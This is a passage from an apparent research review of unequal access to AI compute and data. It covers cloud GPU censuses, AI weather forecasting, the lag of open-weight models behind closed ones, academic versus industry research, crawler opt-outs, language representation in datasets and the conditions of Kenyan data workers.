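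Lehdonvirta and colleagues use "Compute North" for countries with chips suited to training models, "Compute South" for countries whose chips are better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Deserts" for the rest. These labels do not match the usual division between rich and poor countries. Switzerland and Taiwan had only the V100, a chip from 2017, which puts them in the Compute South with Peru and Indonesia, although Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

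A later census by the same team added three European providers. It found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only South American country listed, and South Africa the only African one. The earlier census had also found GPUs in Argentina, Chile and Peru, and five more GPU regions in China. Either the providers retired old chips or the researchers narrowed their definition of an AI chip, so comparing the two censuses does not reliably show a trend.

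The new census also recorded who runs each of the 132 AI cloud regions. Only 26 are in the United States, but American companies run 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, as The Decoder reports. The European Union has 27 of the regions, so European companies run at most six of those. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute? (2025)*, a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, argues that claiming legal jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily give a government control of it.

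The biggest weakness of these censuses is that they do not count chips, so a region with a few dozen GPUs counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked ten experts about chip numbers, three of them from the cloud companies. None could or would give figures, though they generally agreed that American regions probably had more of any given chip. The first census also left out Google's TPUs, private clusters and government supercomputers. For these reasons, the United States has about 20 per cent of the regions in the later census but about 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues. The share of computing power is the better guide to who can train large models, while the census is more useful to a start-up in Nairobi that wants to know whether it can rent a chip without sending its data abroad.

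The OECD has since automated the method and sorts chips into tiers. Chips in the top tier can train models, those in the middle tier can adapt and run them, and those in the lowest AI-capable tier can only run them. The data still show which chips are available but not how many.

### Weather forecasting without local compute

Weather forecasting is a good test of whether countries that can import AI models also need to be able to train them. AI forecasts are now in use, every country needs forecasts, and anyone can compare them with the actual weather.

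AI has made forecasting much cheaper, and running a trained weather model takes far less computing than training it. In *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) dispute enthusiasts' claim that this has democratised forecasting. These climate researchers, most of them at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, trace how inequality enters at each stage of making a model.

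Most leading AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with the output of a conventional forecasting model. ERA5 covers the whole globe, but where there are few weather stations, its values come mostly from the forecasting model. Its rainfall data come largely from that model's physics, not from rain gauges. In the southern and central Amazon, reconstructions of this sort show marked drying that observational records do not. An AI model trained on them learns these errors, and the usual benchmarks miss the problem because they often rely on the same data.

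Almost all the teams that train the models are partnerships between national weather or computing centres in richer countries and a few companies, such as Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Huawei. They usually train a model to minimise its average error over the whole globe. Mozaffari and colleagues argue that this favours regions with plenty of data. That argument fits a model trained on raw station readings better than one trained on ERA5, which has a value for every square of the map. But a global average gives no extra weight to the places where a bad forecast does the most harm, and it encourages smooth predictions that understate extreme events.

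One study they cite found that the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts performed better overall than the centre's conventional model, but wealthier and more densely populated regions gained more. Poorer regions already had much less accurate forecasts. According to another study they cite, a seven-day temperature forecast in a high-income country is more accurate than a one-day forecast in a low-income country.

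It is hard to say how much of this gap in accuracy is due to compute. The gap is older than AI forecasting, and much of it comes from a lack of weather stations, which more GPUs would not replace. Mozaffari and colleagues do not try to separate the two causes. Their best argument for local compute is that a weather service with its own chips could retrain a model on its own station records and judge it on the floods or heatwaves that matter locally, while a service without them has to accept the developers' priorities. They also doubt that better predictions help much by themselves. They found almost no rigorous evidence that AI early-warning systems improve people's health, and they suggest that spending on basic public health might achieve far more.

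### How far behind the downloadable models are

How much open-weight models make up for a lack of chips depends partly on how far they lag behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched or beaten each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmark results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

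On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier leading releases lagged by 71 to 130 days, so the gap shows no clear sign of closing or widening.

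Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both estimates compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the real lag longer.

Three or four months is a short wait for most purposes, and the model is cheap to use. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

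Kimi K3.1 Pro is hard to run on one's own machines because of its size. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 35 of them, or about 18 if the parameters are compressed to half a byte each. An academic with eight of these GPUs cannot load it. Smaller open-weight models fit, and those are the ones most researchers can study and adapt on their own hardware.

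Training such a model from scratch takes far more computing power. Colossus's 200,000 chips can in theory do 2 × 10^20 operations a second, or about 10^15 each. At that speed, Princeton's 300 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, while Colossus would need six days. A university can skip this work by downloading the weights, but to train the model differently, with other data or another aim, it would need the original data and code as well as the chips.

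Fully open models are released with their data and code. The best known are Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, and the Swiss model Apertus. Both are much smaller than the leading open-weight models. The largest version of Apertus, released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the largest Olmo 3 model, released that November, has 32 billion. Size is a poor measure of quality, but it shows roughly what a public or charitable budget could pay for.

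A census of commercial clouds leaves out public supercomputers. The 2023 census placed Switzerland, a small, rich country, in the Compute South, yet two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained the Apertus model from scratch on Alps, a public supercomputer, and published everything. The same census found no GPUs in the commercial cloud regions of Finland or Spain, which made them Compute Deserts, but both countries host large public supercomputers. A country with neither a cloud region nor a public machine would have to rent chips abroad.

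Making an AI model free to download does not ensure that people can use it. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the share is probably still below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that poor internet connections in these regions can be as much of a barrier as a shortage of chips.

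## Publication records and surveys of researchers

Researchers have studied how much the compute divide matters to science by examining publications and by asking scientists what limits their work. The two methods seem to give conflicting results. Universities have almost disappeared from the records of who builds the largest models, but most academics in the biggest survey had more pressing concerns than compute.

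### Who builds the largest models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) selects, from a database of about 650 notable models, the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up entirely of industry researchers built 81 per cent. General growth in model size cannot explain this change, because the method compares each model only with others of its period. The study also excludes models that counted as notable only because many people used them, since companies already have customers and universities do not.

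Universities are least common among the developers of language models and image generators. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industry laboratories built 16 on their own and universities built one. The largest such model by an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which was trained on protein sequences. Although the team had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, it used less than 1 per cent of the compute used for industry's largest model.

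Ahmed and Wahed followed their 2020 study of the shift in conference papers with a 2023 article in *Science*, written with Neil Thompson of MIT. They set out the findings at greater length in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*. Industry's share of the biggest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. They also followed 20 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Companies, alone or with university partners, held the top score on 26 per cent of them in 2013 and 90 per cent in 2022. These figures include joint work, and a professor who works with Google may have lost independence but still has access. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

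As with the earlier shift in conference papers, compute may not be the only reason. The same article in *Science* showed that companies hired 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2004 and almost 70 per cent in 2020. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of compute by comparing 25 subfields of machine learning, with about 1.2 million publications between them. A 10 per cent rise in compute-related words in abstracts went with a 1.7 per cent fall in academic-only teams' share of papers, and a 2.8 per cent fall in language modelling. This is better evidence about compute than a simple trend over time, but the measure is crude because the list of compute-related words includes "size", "days" and "engineering".

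Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from academia. Apertus, which Swiss universities released in 2025, shows that exceptions are possible.

### The compute behind an ordinary paper

Most AI researchers never try to build a leading model. To study the wider field, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "large language model". They found 5,889 papers on foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that other people can adapt to many tasks. These papers made up 2 per cent of accepted papers in 2022 and 35 per cent in 2024.

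Their abstract gives a different total, 6,517. According to the appendix, Hao and colleagues added 751 papers that had been rejected by or withdrawn from one conference, ICLR, and then removed 123 duplicates. Their best-known comparison, of 4,851 papers from academia with 1,425 from industry, almost certainly includes the rejected and withdrawn papers, although the text presents it as a count of published work. With 239 papers from hospitals, independent researchers and others, these counts add up to 6,515, nearly the same as the abstract's total. Academia's share is about three quarters.

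That share depends on how one labels a paper. Hao and colleagues classified each paper by the senior author's employer, so a paper that a professor supervised and a company's staff mostly wrote counts as academic. Academia also leads because it has more institutions than industry has companies. The 611 academic institutions averaged about eight papers each and the 163 companies about nine, and no university published as many as Google or Microsoft.

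The median paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46. A few very large projects can produce a gap like that. In the abstract, Hao and colleagues write that they found no strong link between computing resources and whether a team was academic or industrial. In the body they also compare total processing speed, which accounts for how fast each chip is, and industry dominates the top of that range. Both findings fit the data, but the second is not in the abstract. Papers on pre-training, which made up only 13 per cent of the total, used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

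These figures come from incomplete records. Only about one paper in six appeared to state how many GPUs the research had used, partly because the software missed some counts. Hao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to read the papers. In a test set of 312 papers, human readers found a GPU count in 172 and the model found one in 116.

They also surveyed 229 first authors, recruited through university email lists and social media with $20 gift cards. For 140 papers, they could compare the author's answer with the published number of GPUs. In 65 of those 140 papers (46 per cent), the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated. In 21 the author had used fewer, and in 54 the numbers matched. People who answer a survey about computing for a gift card may not be typical, but the reasons they gave for the higher numbers are believable. Some had left experiments out of the final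 paper, and others had used several sets of machines and reported one. Four GPUs is probably an underestimate of what a typical project needs, since failed attempts use chips too.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPU details from 13,921 papers at three language-processing conferences from 2020 to 2025 to examine whether more hardware leads to more influence. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the 20 per cent with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of reported capability each year but only 27 to 32 per cent of citations. After controlling for topic, year and team size, a tenfold increase in hardware was associated with a small rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank. Hardware explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in citations.

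This is the most encouraging result for researchers with few chips, but it applies only to people who published at a leading conference, and only to the 38.5 per cent of papers that gave both the type and the number of GPUs.

### What researchers say holds them back

Surveys can reach researchers directly, including those who dropped a project. Gelles and colleagues received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from AI researchers in the United States in the spring and summer of 2022. They asked about the project that respondents thought had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent rated specialised talent as very or extremely important to that project's success, against 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. About half said they would first use a doubled budget to hire people, and about a fifth said they would first spend it on compute.

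Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Academics spent less money on computing than industry researchers, but the two groups reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour) and being similarly worried about the future.

Heavy users of compute were the exception. The more GPU-hours respondents had used, the more they feared that a shortage would stop them contributing, and academics at the upper end of the range worried most. Gelles and colleagues warn governments that a subsidy open to everyone could widen the gap among academics if heavy users are the keenest to get more compute and the best able to use it. The results call for some caution because fewer than 2 per cent of the roughly 31,000 people on the survey's list took part.

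Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days*. Respondents could typically use a handful of GPUs for days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower, and one waited two or three days for a turn. Access varied widely among respondents. One at an American liberal arts college had four gaming-grade GPUs in a desktop computer and no cluster. Another in Oman had trouble finding GPUs in the region, while one in Switzerland was looking forward to a national system with 10,000 H100s.

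The survey provides limited evidence because it had only fifty volunteers, most of them PhD students. Allen and Taufer, computer scientists at Wyoming and Tennessee, still used it for a figure on academics' access to GPUs in November 2026, when it was two and a half years old. They call for new surveys and interviews to test whether the costs of taking part in research are pushing people out, and they say the results might prove their worries wrong. They also note how little systematic evidence there is about regional and mainly undergraduate universities, where one would expect a shortage to hurt most.

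### Why these findings can all be true

Besiroglu and colleagues looked at a few hundred very large models, while Hao and colleagues looked at thousands of papers, most of which adapt or test a model that somebody else trained. Universities can therefore write three quarters of the papers and still build only one of the year's 23 models at the billion-parameter scale. Few papers attempt large-scale training, so an average over the whole field reveals little about it.

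Accepted papers also record only the projects that were feasible. A researcher who wanted 500 GPUs and had four either changed the project or dropped it, and a dropped project produces no paper. ICLR publishes its rejections, so Hao and colleagues could compare accepted and rejected papers there. Rejected papers had used only slightly less hardware, which is reassuring about the reviewers, but the comparison leaves out work that nobody started. The survey by Gelles and colleagues comes closer to measuring that missing work. Over the previous two years, 76 per cent of their respondents had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute, and only 43 per cent had never rejected one for that reason.

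Researchers choose questions they have the resources to study, and this affects how they answer surveys. One respondent told Gelles and colleagues, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. Researchers who have settled on questions that need little compute will truthfully report that compute is not their main obstacle. Whether the field loses anything depends on what they would have studied otherwise. Most of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed said they would run more compute-intensive experiments if they had the hardware, so at least some of the adaptation is reluctant.

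Measuring compute in GPU-hours also hides part of the gap, because it treats all chips alike. An A100, a data-centre chip that cost $19,000 in 2024, does more than four times as much arithmetic per second as an RTX 3090, a $1,300 desktop card. Academics and industry researchers can therefore report the same hours after doing very different amounts of computing. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the peak speed of hardware in papers from NeurIPS, another leading conference, and found that industry-affiliated teams had hardware about five times as powerful on average.

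Gelles and colleagues finished their survey months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They concluded that the compute needs of foundation models affected a small minority of researchers, which was fair at the time. Two years later, a third of the papers at the conferences that Hao and colleagues studied were about foundation models. Most of those papers still needed only a few GPUs, because the researchers started from a pretrained model. The compute shortage may now mostly take the form of dependence on whoever released that model, which a survey question about GPU-hours would not detect.

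### Whether outsiders can test the leading models

Exclusion would matter less if outsiders could still check what companies build. The most demanding check is to retrain the model, changing one ingredient at a time. For example, people at first credited much of the success of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text, to its training objective, the formula used to score its errors. More controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought, but these came three years after the model. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the delay led the field to settle on one approach too early, and that it would have helped if more groups had been able to run such tests.

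Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated which models an academic could retrain. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Four A100s could retrain it in 18 days with careful settings, or 41 days with default settings. Pythia-6.9B would take the same four chips 170 days. These figures are projections from the time taken by a few training steps, but they suggest a rough limit: an academic group willing to wait weeks can replicate a model of a billion parameters but will struggle with one of seven billion, which is still far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion.

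Most scrutiny of AI models does not require retraining them. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-recognition systems had racial and gender biases without building a rival system. Nearly half the papers Hao and colleagues collected are about running finished models, and about a third are empirical studies of how models behave. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021.

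Researchers who study a closed model depend on the company that runs it for access. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that researchers at poorer universities often rely on the free versions of commercial systems, which the provider can restrict or withdraw at any time. A finding about such a system may be impossible to repeat a year later because the system is no longer available. Chen and colleagues add that papers whose authors only query a company's model report no hardware, so they appear to need no compute even though they use a great deal of the company's.

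Companies also disclose less about their methods. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced a new model. Academic teams had released their code for 81 per cent of their papers, while the researchers' statistical model implies a rate of about 49 per cent for teams drawn wholly from industry. The sample is small, and code release became more common over the period, but the direction of the difference is what one would expect from firms with trade secrets.

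Besiroglu and colleagues accept the argument that companies can do much of the checking themselves, since companies see how a system behaves with millions of users, which no university can, and lose customers when a product fails. But they doubt that this is enough, because customers cannot easily judge the risks of AI and being first to market may be more profitable than being careful. They prefer independent audits and "structured access", in which a company lets approved researchers examine a model under controlled conditions. Structured access requires little compute from the researcher, but someone must decide who gets it, and Besiroglu and colleagues worry that the well-connected would benefit first.

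The evidence that unequal access to compute excludes researchers is stronger than the evidence that it weakens outside scrutiny of AI models. These studies don't measure how many more flaws outsiders would have found with more compute. When researchers study how a released model behaves, permission to test it often matters more than the amount of compute they have.

### Whether company money changes the questions

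Critics also fear that researchers who depend on companies will stop asking questions the companies dislike. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured this dependence by searching the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers at ten AI conferences. The share with company funding rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of all papers in the last five years of the study. Of the foundation-model papers in Hao and colleagues' sample that named a type of funder, 29 per cent had corporate money and 85 per cent had government money; some had both.

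Companies fund a minority of published AI research, though both figures probably understate their role because authors do not always acknowledge support and a company's own staff do not need grants. Gnewuch and Ruas also worked from the names of funders, so their data do not distinguish cash grants from gifts of cloud credits.

Between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with none. Company-funded papers increasingly cite one another, although the preference is slight, at about 2 per cent. Companies may simply back researchers who were already successful, or fields that were already growing, so these figures do not show that funding changed what anyone studied.

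The nearest thing to evidence that industry funding steers research comes from a neighbouring field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that about half of published research had ties to industry. These ties were concentrated in studies of why users share misinformation and were scarcer in studies of how the platforms themselves work, which are more likely to reveal harm that a company caused. Companies could produce this pattern by drawing attention away from their products, or merely by funding work they found useful and leaving the rest alone. The study does not claim that funding redirected anyone. For AI, Chesterman and Loy cite evidence that corporate safety research concentrates on work before release, such as alignment and testing, and gives less attention to problems like bias that appear once people are using a system. That evidence concerns research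 in companies' own laboratories, not academic research that companies fund.

A company can also influence research without funding it. Openly releasing a model attracts researchers to it, and the release of BERT probably did more to direct academic work than any grant programme could have. Besiroglu and colleagues note that firms have reasons to want this, since outsiders then test and improve their technology for free. Many academics would consider this a good arrangement.

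Public funding also influences what researchers study. Allen and Taufer worry that universities are hiring and investing to match a few national priorities, including AI, and that researchers seeking promotion will study whatever attracts grants. The success rate for applicants to the US National Science Foundation fell from 26 to 19 per cent in the 2025 financial year, which gives them more reason to avoid risky proposals. Replacing company support with government support would give government, rather than researchers, more control over the research agenda.

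A convincing test would compare what researchers studied after narrowly winning a company's grant or computing credits with what others studied after narrowly missing out. It would require the lists of applicants, which the companies hold.

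## Audits of training data: who can collect it, and whom it represents

Even a university with enough chips needs data to train a model. For language models, this data has mostly been text from the web, which for years almost anyone could copy. Since 2023, many website owners have started refusing to let AI developers copy their text. Researchers measure these refusals by auditing training data, which means tracing a dataset back to the sites it came from. They also audit datasets to find out whose languages they contain and who prepared them.

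### How developers collect web text, and how sites refuse

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that move from link to link and save each page. A large company can run its own crawlers, while a small team can start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has saved hundreds of billions of pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. Researchers have filtered Common Crawl's pages into ready-made training sets such as C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma.

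Site owners usually turn crawlers away with robots.txt, a text file that lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should avoid. The convention dates from 1994 and has no legal force of its own. Owners must name every crawler they object to or block all crawlers, including search engines. Blocking GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, does not block ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages while a user waits for an answer. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which compliance with robots.txt varied with the crawler and the instruction.

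Website owners can make finer distinctions in their terms of service, such as allowing research but not commercial use. These terms may give owners grounds to sue, but most crawlers ignore them. Owners have firmer control if their server refuses to send the page. Cloudflare, which carries more than 16 per cent of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026).

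Publishers can also sell access. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that some news sites allowed one company's crawlers because of a licensing agreement and refused the rest. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde all allowed OpenAI's crawlers and explicitly refused others.

### What the 2024 audit found

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI training data comes from, carried out the first large audit of these refusals. The audit, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), covered about 14,000 sites. Some 4,000 of them contributed the most text to the datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The researchers used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to recover old versions of each site's robots.txt file and terms, month by month from January 2016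 to April 2024.

In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the text in the three datasets came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler. By April 2024 that share was 5 to 7 per cent. Among the largest sites it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, and among large news sites from 3 to nearly 45 per cent. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced named AI crawlers, which site owners could block specifically. Sites that supplied 45 per cent of the text in C4 also had terms of service that restricted crawling or AI use.

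These figures sound more drastic than they are, because Longpre and colleagues count text as restricted if its site blocks any one of seven organisations, even if it blocks only OpenAI. Sites that blocked OpenAI held 26 per cent of the text from C4's largest sources. The share was 13 per cent each for Anthropic and Common Crawl, 10 per cent for Google's AI crawler and 4 per cent for Meta. Some of the differences are accidental. In the audit, 4.5 per cent of sites tried to block Anthropic under names that Anthropic says it does not use, and did not block its real crawler.

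A new block on crawling also does not affect copies made earlier. C4, for example, comes from an April 2019 crawl, and anyone can still download it. Blocks therefore mostly restrict access to newer text, and they most disadvantage developers who start collecting late.

### Blocks, archives and a settlement since 2024

Websites have continued to refuse AI crawlers, though no later audit repeats the 2024 audit's method closely enough to extend its figures. *Towards an Agent-First Web* reports that between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers. The 2025 audit of crawler restrictions counted sites, not text, and found that about 6 per cent refused the crawlers that fetch pages on a user's behalf for OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity, while 4 per cent refused Google's search crawler.

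Site owners have a commercial reason to treat search crawlers and AI crawlers differently. In mid-2025 Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Search is also becoming less useful to site owners. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a study of 68,879 Google searches in which people clicked an ordinary result 15 per cent of the time when there was no AI-generated summary and 8 per cent when there was one. They clicked a source named in the summary 1 per cent of the time.

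Publishers have since begun to restrict non-profit web archives, which they suspect AI companies use to obtain their content indirectly. By May 2026, Nieman Lab's *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026) had found 382 news sites that disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers, 342 of them local. The count was up from 241 earlier in the year, partly because the later count covered more sites. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, said the archive has controls against large-scale extraction, according to Fortune (2026). In April, a trade association wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, that had opted out and wanted their existing pages removed, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

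On 20 July 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books the company had taken from pirate websites. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors or publishers have claimed 91 per cent of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the sum was too small, and describes the case as one of dozens brought by copyright owners.

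William Alsup, an earlier judge in the case, had ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but acquiring them from pirate sites was not. By that reasoning, a developer could lawfully buy the books and train on them. At an assumed $20 a copy, 482,000 books would cost a little under $10 million. That is about 2 per cent of the computing bill for a leading training run in early 2026, but far more than a university department could spend on one dataset.

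### Do refusals favour rich developers?

Blocks on web crawlers arguably harm academic groups more than wealthy companies. A company with money can buy a licence, pay a settlement, or rely on data it collected before sites began blocking crawlers. An academic group usually depends on Common Crawl, and site owners who wanted to stop OpenAI have often blocked Common Crawl too. In 2024, sites that fully blocked any of the seven organisations studied also blocked Common Crawl 83 per cent of the time. Longpre and colleagues call academic and non-commercial users "secondary victims", and they note reports that more than 10,000 research articles cite Common Crawl, many of them unrelated to AI. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University, said of Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, "I think the good guys are collateral damage," in The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking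 the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*.

Developers who respect opt-outs also lose text that others can keep using. The Swiss team that built Apertus, a fully open model, removed text from any site that had opted out of popular AI crawlers, including pages that Common Crawl had saved before the owner objected. *Apertus* (2025) reports that English lost more text than other languages. A company that trains on older copies and publishes nothing about its data can keep such text without outsiders being able to tell.

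*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without respecting websites' opt-outs from data collection. As of January 2025, the difference in general knowledge was close to zero, but leaving out the major publishers lowered performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. The models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones need more text, so the loss might grow with scale. A university can probably still build a modest general-purpose model without the sites that opt out, but to build a medical model it may end up negotiating with the same publishers whose journals it already pays for.

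The 2024 figures also give some reason to doubt that blocking protects the leading developers. OpenAI was by far the most heavily blocked, while lesser-known companies benefited from site owners who had never heard of their crawlers. Licensing favours companies that can pay, but blocking by itself seems to favour those that are obscure, started crawling early or ignore robots.txt. No audit has counted the academic projects that refusals stopped, so the size of the harm to researchers is still a guess.

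Writers and news outlets have their own reasons to refuse collection. They did not publish so that companies could build competing products, and refusal is one of the few kinds of leverage they have. Writers in the Anthropic case got paid because they sued, and newspapers can sell licences partly because they can withhold their work. Small sites have little leverage. *terms.txt* reports that Cloudflare describes their choice as allowing AI training or losing visibility, and *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* cites a comparison in which large news publishers that blocked AI crawlers had less traffic than those that did not. If blocking reduced those publishers' traffic, local papers have reason to worry that it would reduce theirs too.

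Collections limited to public-domain and permissively licensed text avoid much of this conflict. One example is the Common Pile, a collection of about eight terabytes that the non-profit EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025. Such collections help researchers with ethical concerns and small budgets, but they contain little recent journalism and can cover only languages with a good deal of published text that is free to use.

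### Whose languages the public datasets hold

For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Wilson, Mair and colleagues collected records of 554,300 datasets from the Hugging Face Hub on 1 December 2025. The Hub, a website where developers share models and data, is the largest public collection of datasets. "Hyper-datafication" is their term for the industrial production of data for AI, including text that models generate and recordings that people make only to train models. Since March 2022, the amount of data added to the Hub each month had grown from tens of terabytes to peaks of more than 1,000 terabytes.

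The top 1 per cent of datasets, 5,543 of them, accounted for 87.3 per cent of all downloads. Anyone can download most of these datasets, so the figure is evidence that users choose the same ones, not that a few companies control the data. This matters for representation because the flaws of a popular dataset end up in many models.

About a tenth of the datasets have a language label. For these, Wilson and colleagues compared each language's share of the data with its share of Common Crawl's pages and its share of the world's speakers.

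| Language | Share of speakers (%) | Share of Common Crawl pages (%) | Share of dataset volume (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5 | 42.1 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 14.3 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Spanish | 6.8 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Arabic | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| French | 3.8 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| German | 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Japanese | 1.5 | 5.6 | 3.1 |

The web already over-represents English, and the people who build datasets add to the skew. Much of the shortfall in Arabic already exists on the web. Spanish has a fair presence online but loses most of its share when people assemble datasets. Wealth explains only part of the imbalance, since French and German also do badly by this measure.

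Counting only single-language datasets somewhat understates languages such as Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, because multilingual datasets hold another 35 per cent of the volume and include some of each. Smaller languages rarely appear outside multilingual datasets. Wilson and colleagues found 7,934 languages on the Hub, 96 per cent of them only in multilingual datasets. Of the 306 with a dataset of their own, 97 have exactly one. A researcher trying to find out why a model gives poor medical advice in one of these languages would have very little data to inspect or use for retraining.

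### The people who prepare the data

Wilson and colleagues also surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025, using a ten-question form sent through a messaging channel run by a local data workers' collective. Most of the workers label data, marking what an image or text contains, and half moderate content. People who join the channel may have more grievances or more experience than other workers, and nobody checked the answers against contracts or payslips. The survey is good evidence of conditions that exist in Kenya, but it cannot reliably show how common they are.

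The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540, and only one respondent earned more than $500. About half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. At 50 hours a week, $250 a month is about $1.15 an hour.

Two thirds of the 134 respondents reported exposure to graphic material such as violence or sexual abuse, and 60 saw it every day. Those who saw more of it did not earn more, even after the researchers accounted for hours and experience. Seventy-nine said they had worked directly for a large technology company at some point, 51 of them for OpenAI. Half of the 79 reported daily exposure, compared with about a third of the others. Wilson and colleagues did not ask whether the exposure happened in those jobs, and they warn against treating the link as causal.

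These workers accepted the job and are paid for it, so the harm is not strictly an externality. That distinction is less reassuring in a country where, according to an employers' federation figure cited in the paper, 67 per cent of young people are unemployed. The developer can pay little for disturbing work because the workers have few alternatives.

### The energy that stored data uses

Wilson and colleagues estimate that storing all the datasets on Hugging Face has used about 1 gigawatt-hour (GWh) of electricity. They assume that keeping one terabyte for a year takes 60 kilowatt-hours, and multiply that by the size and age of each dataset. The total is roughly a twentieth of the 21.5 GWh that Meta reported for training a single model, Llama 3.1.

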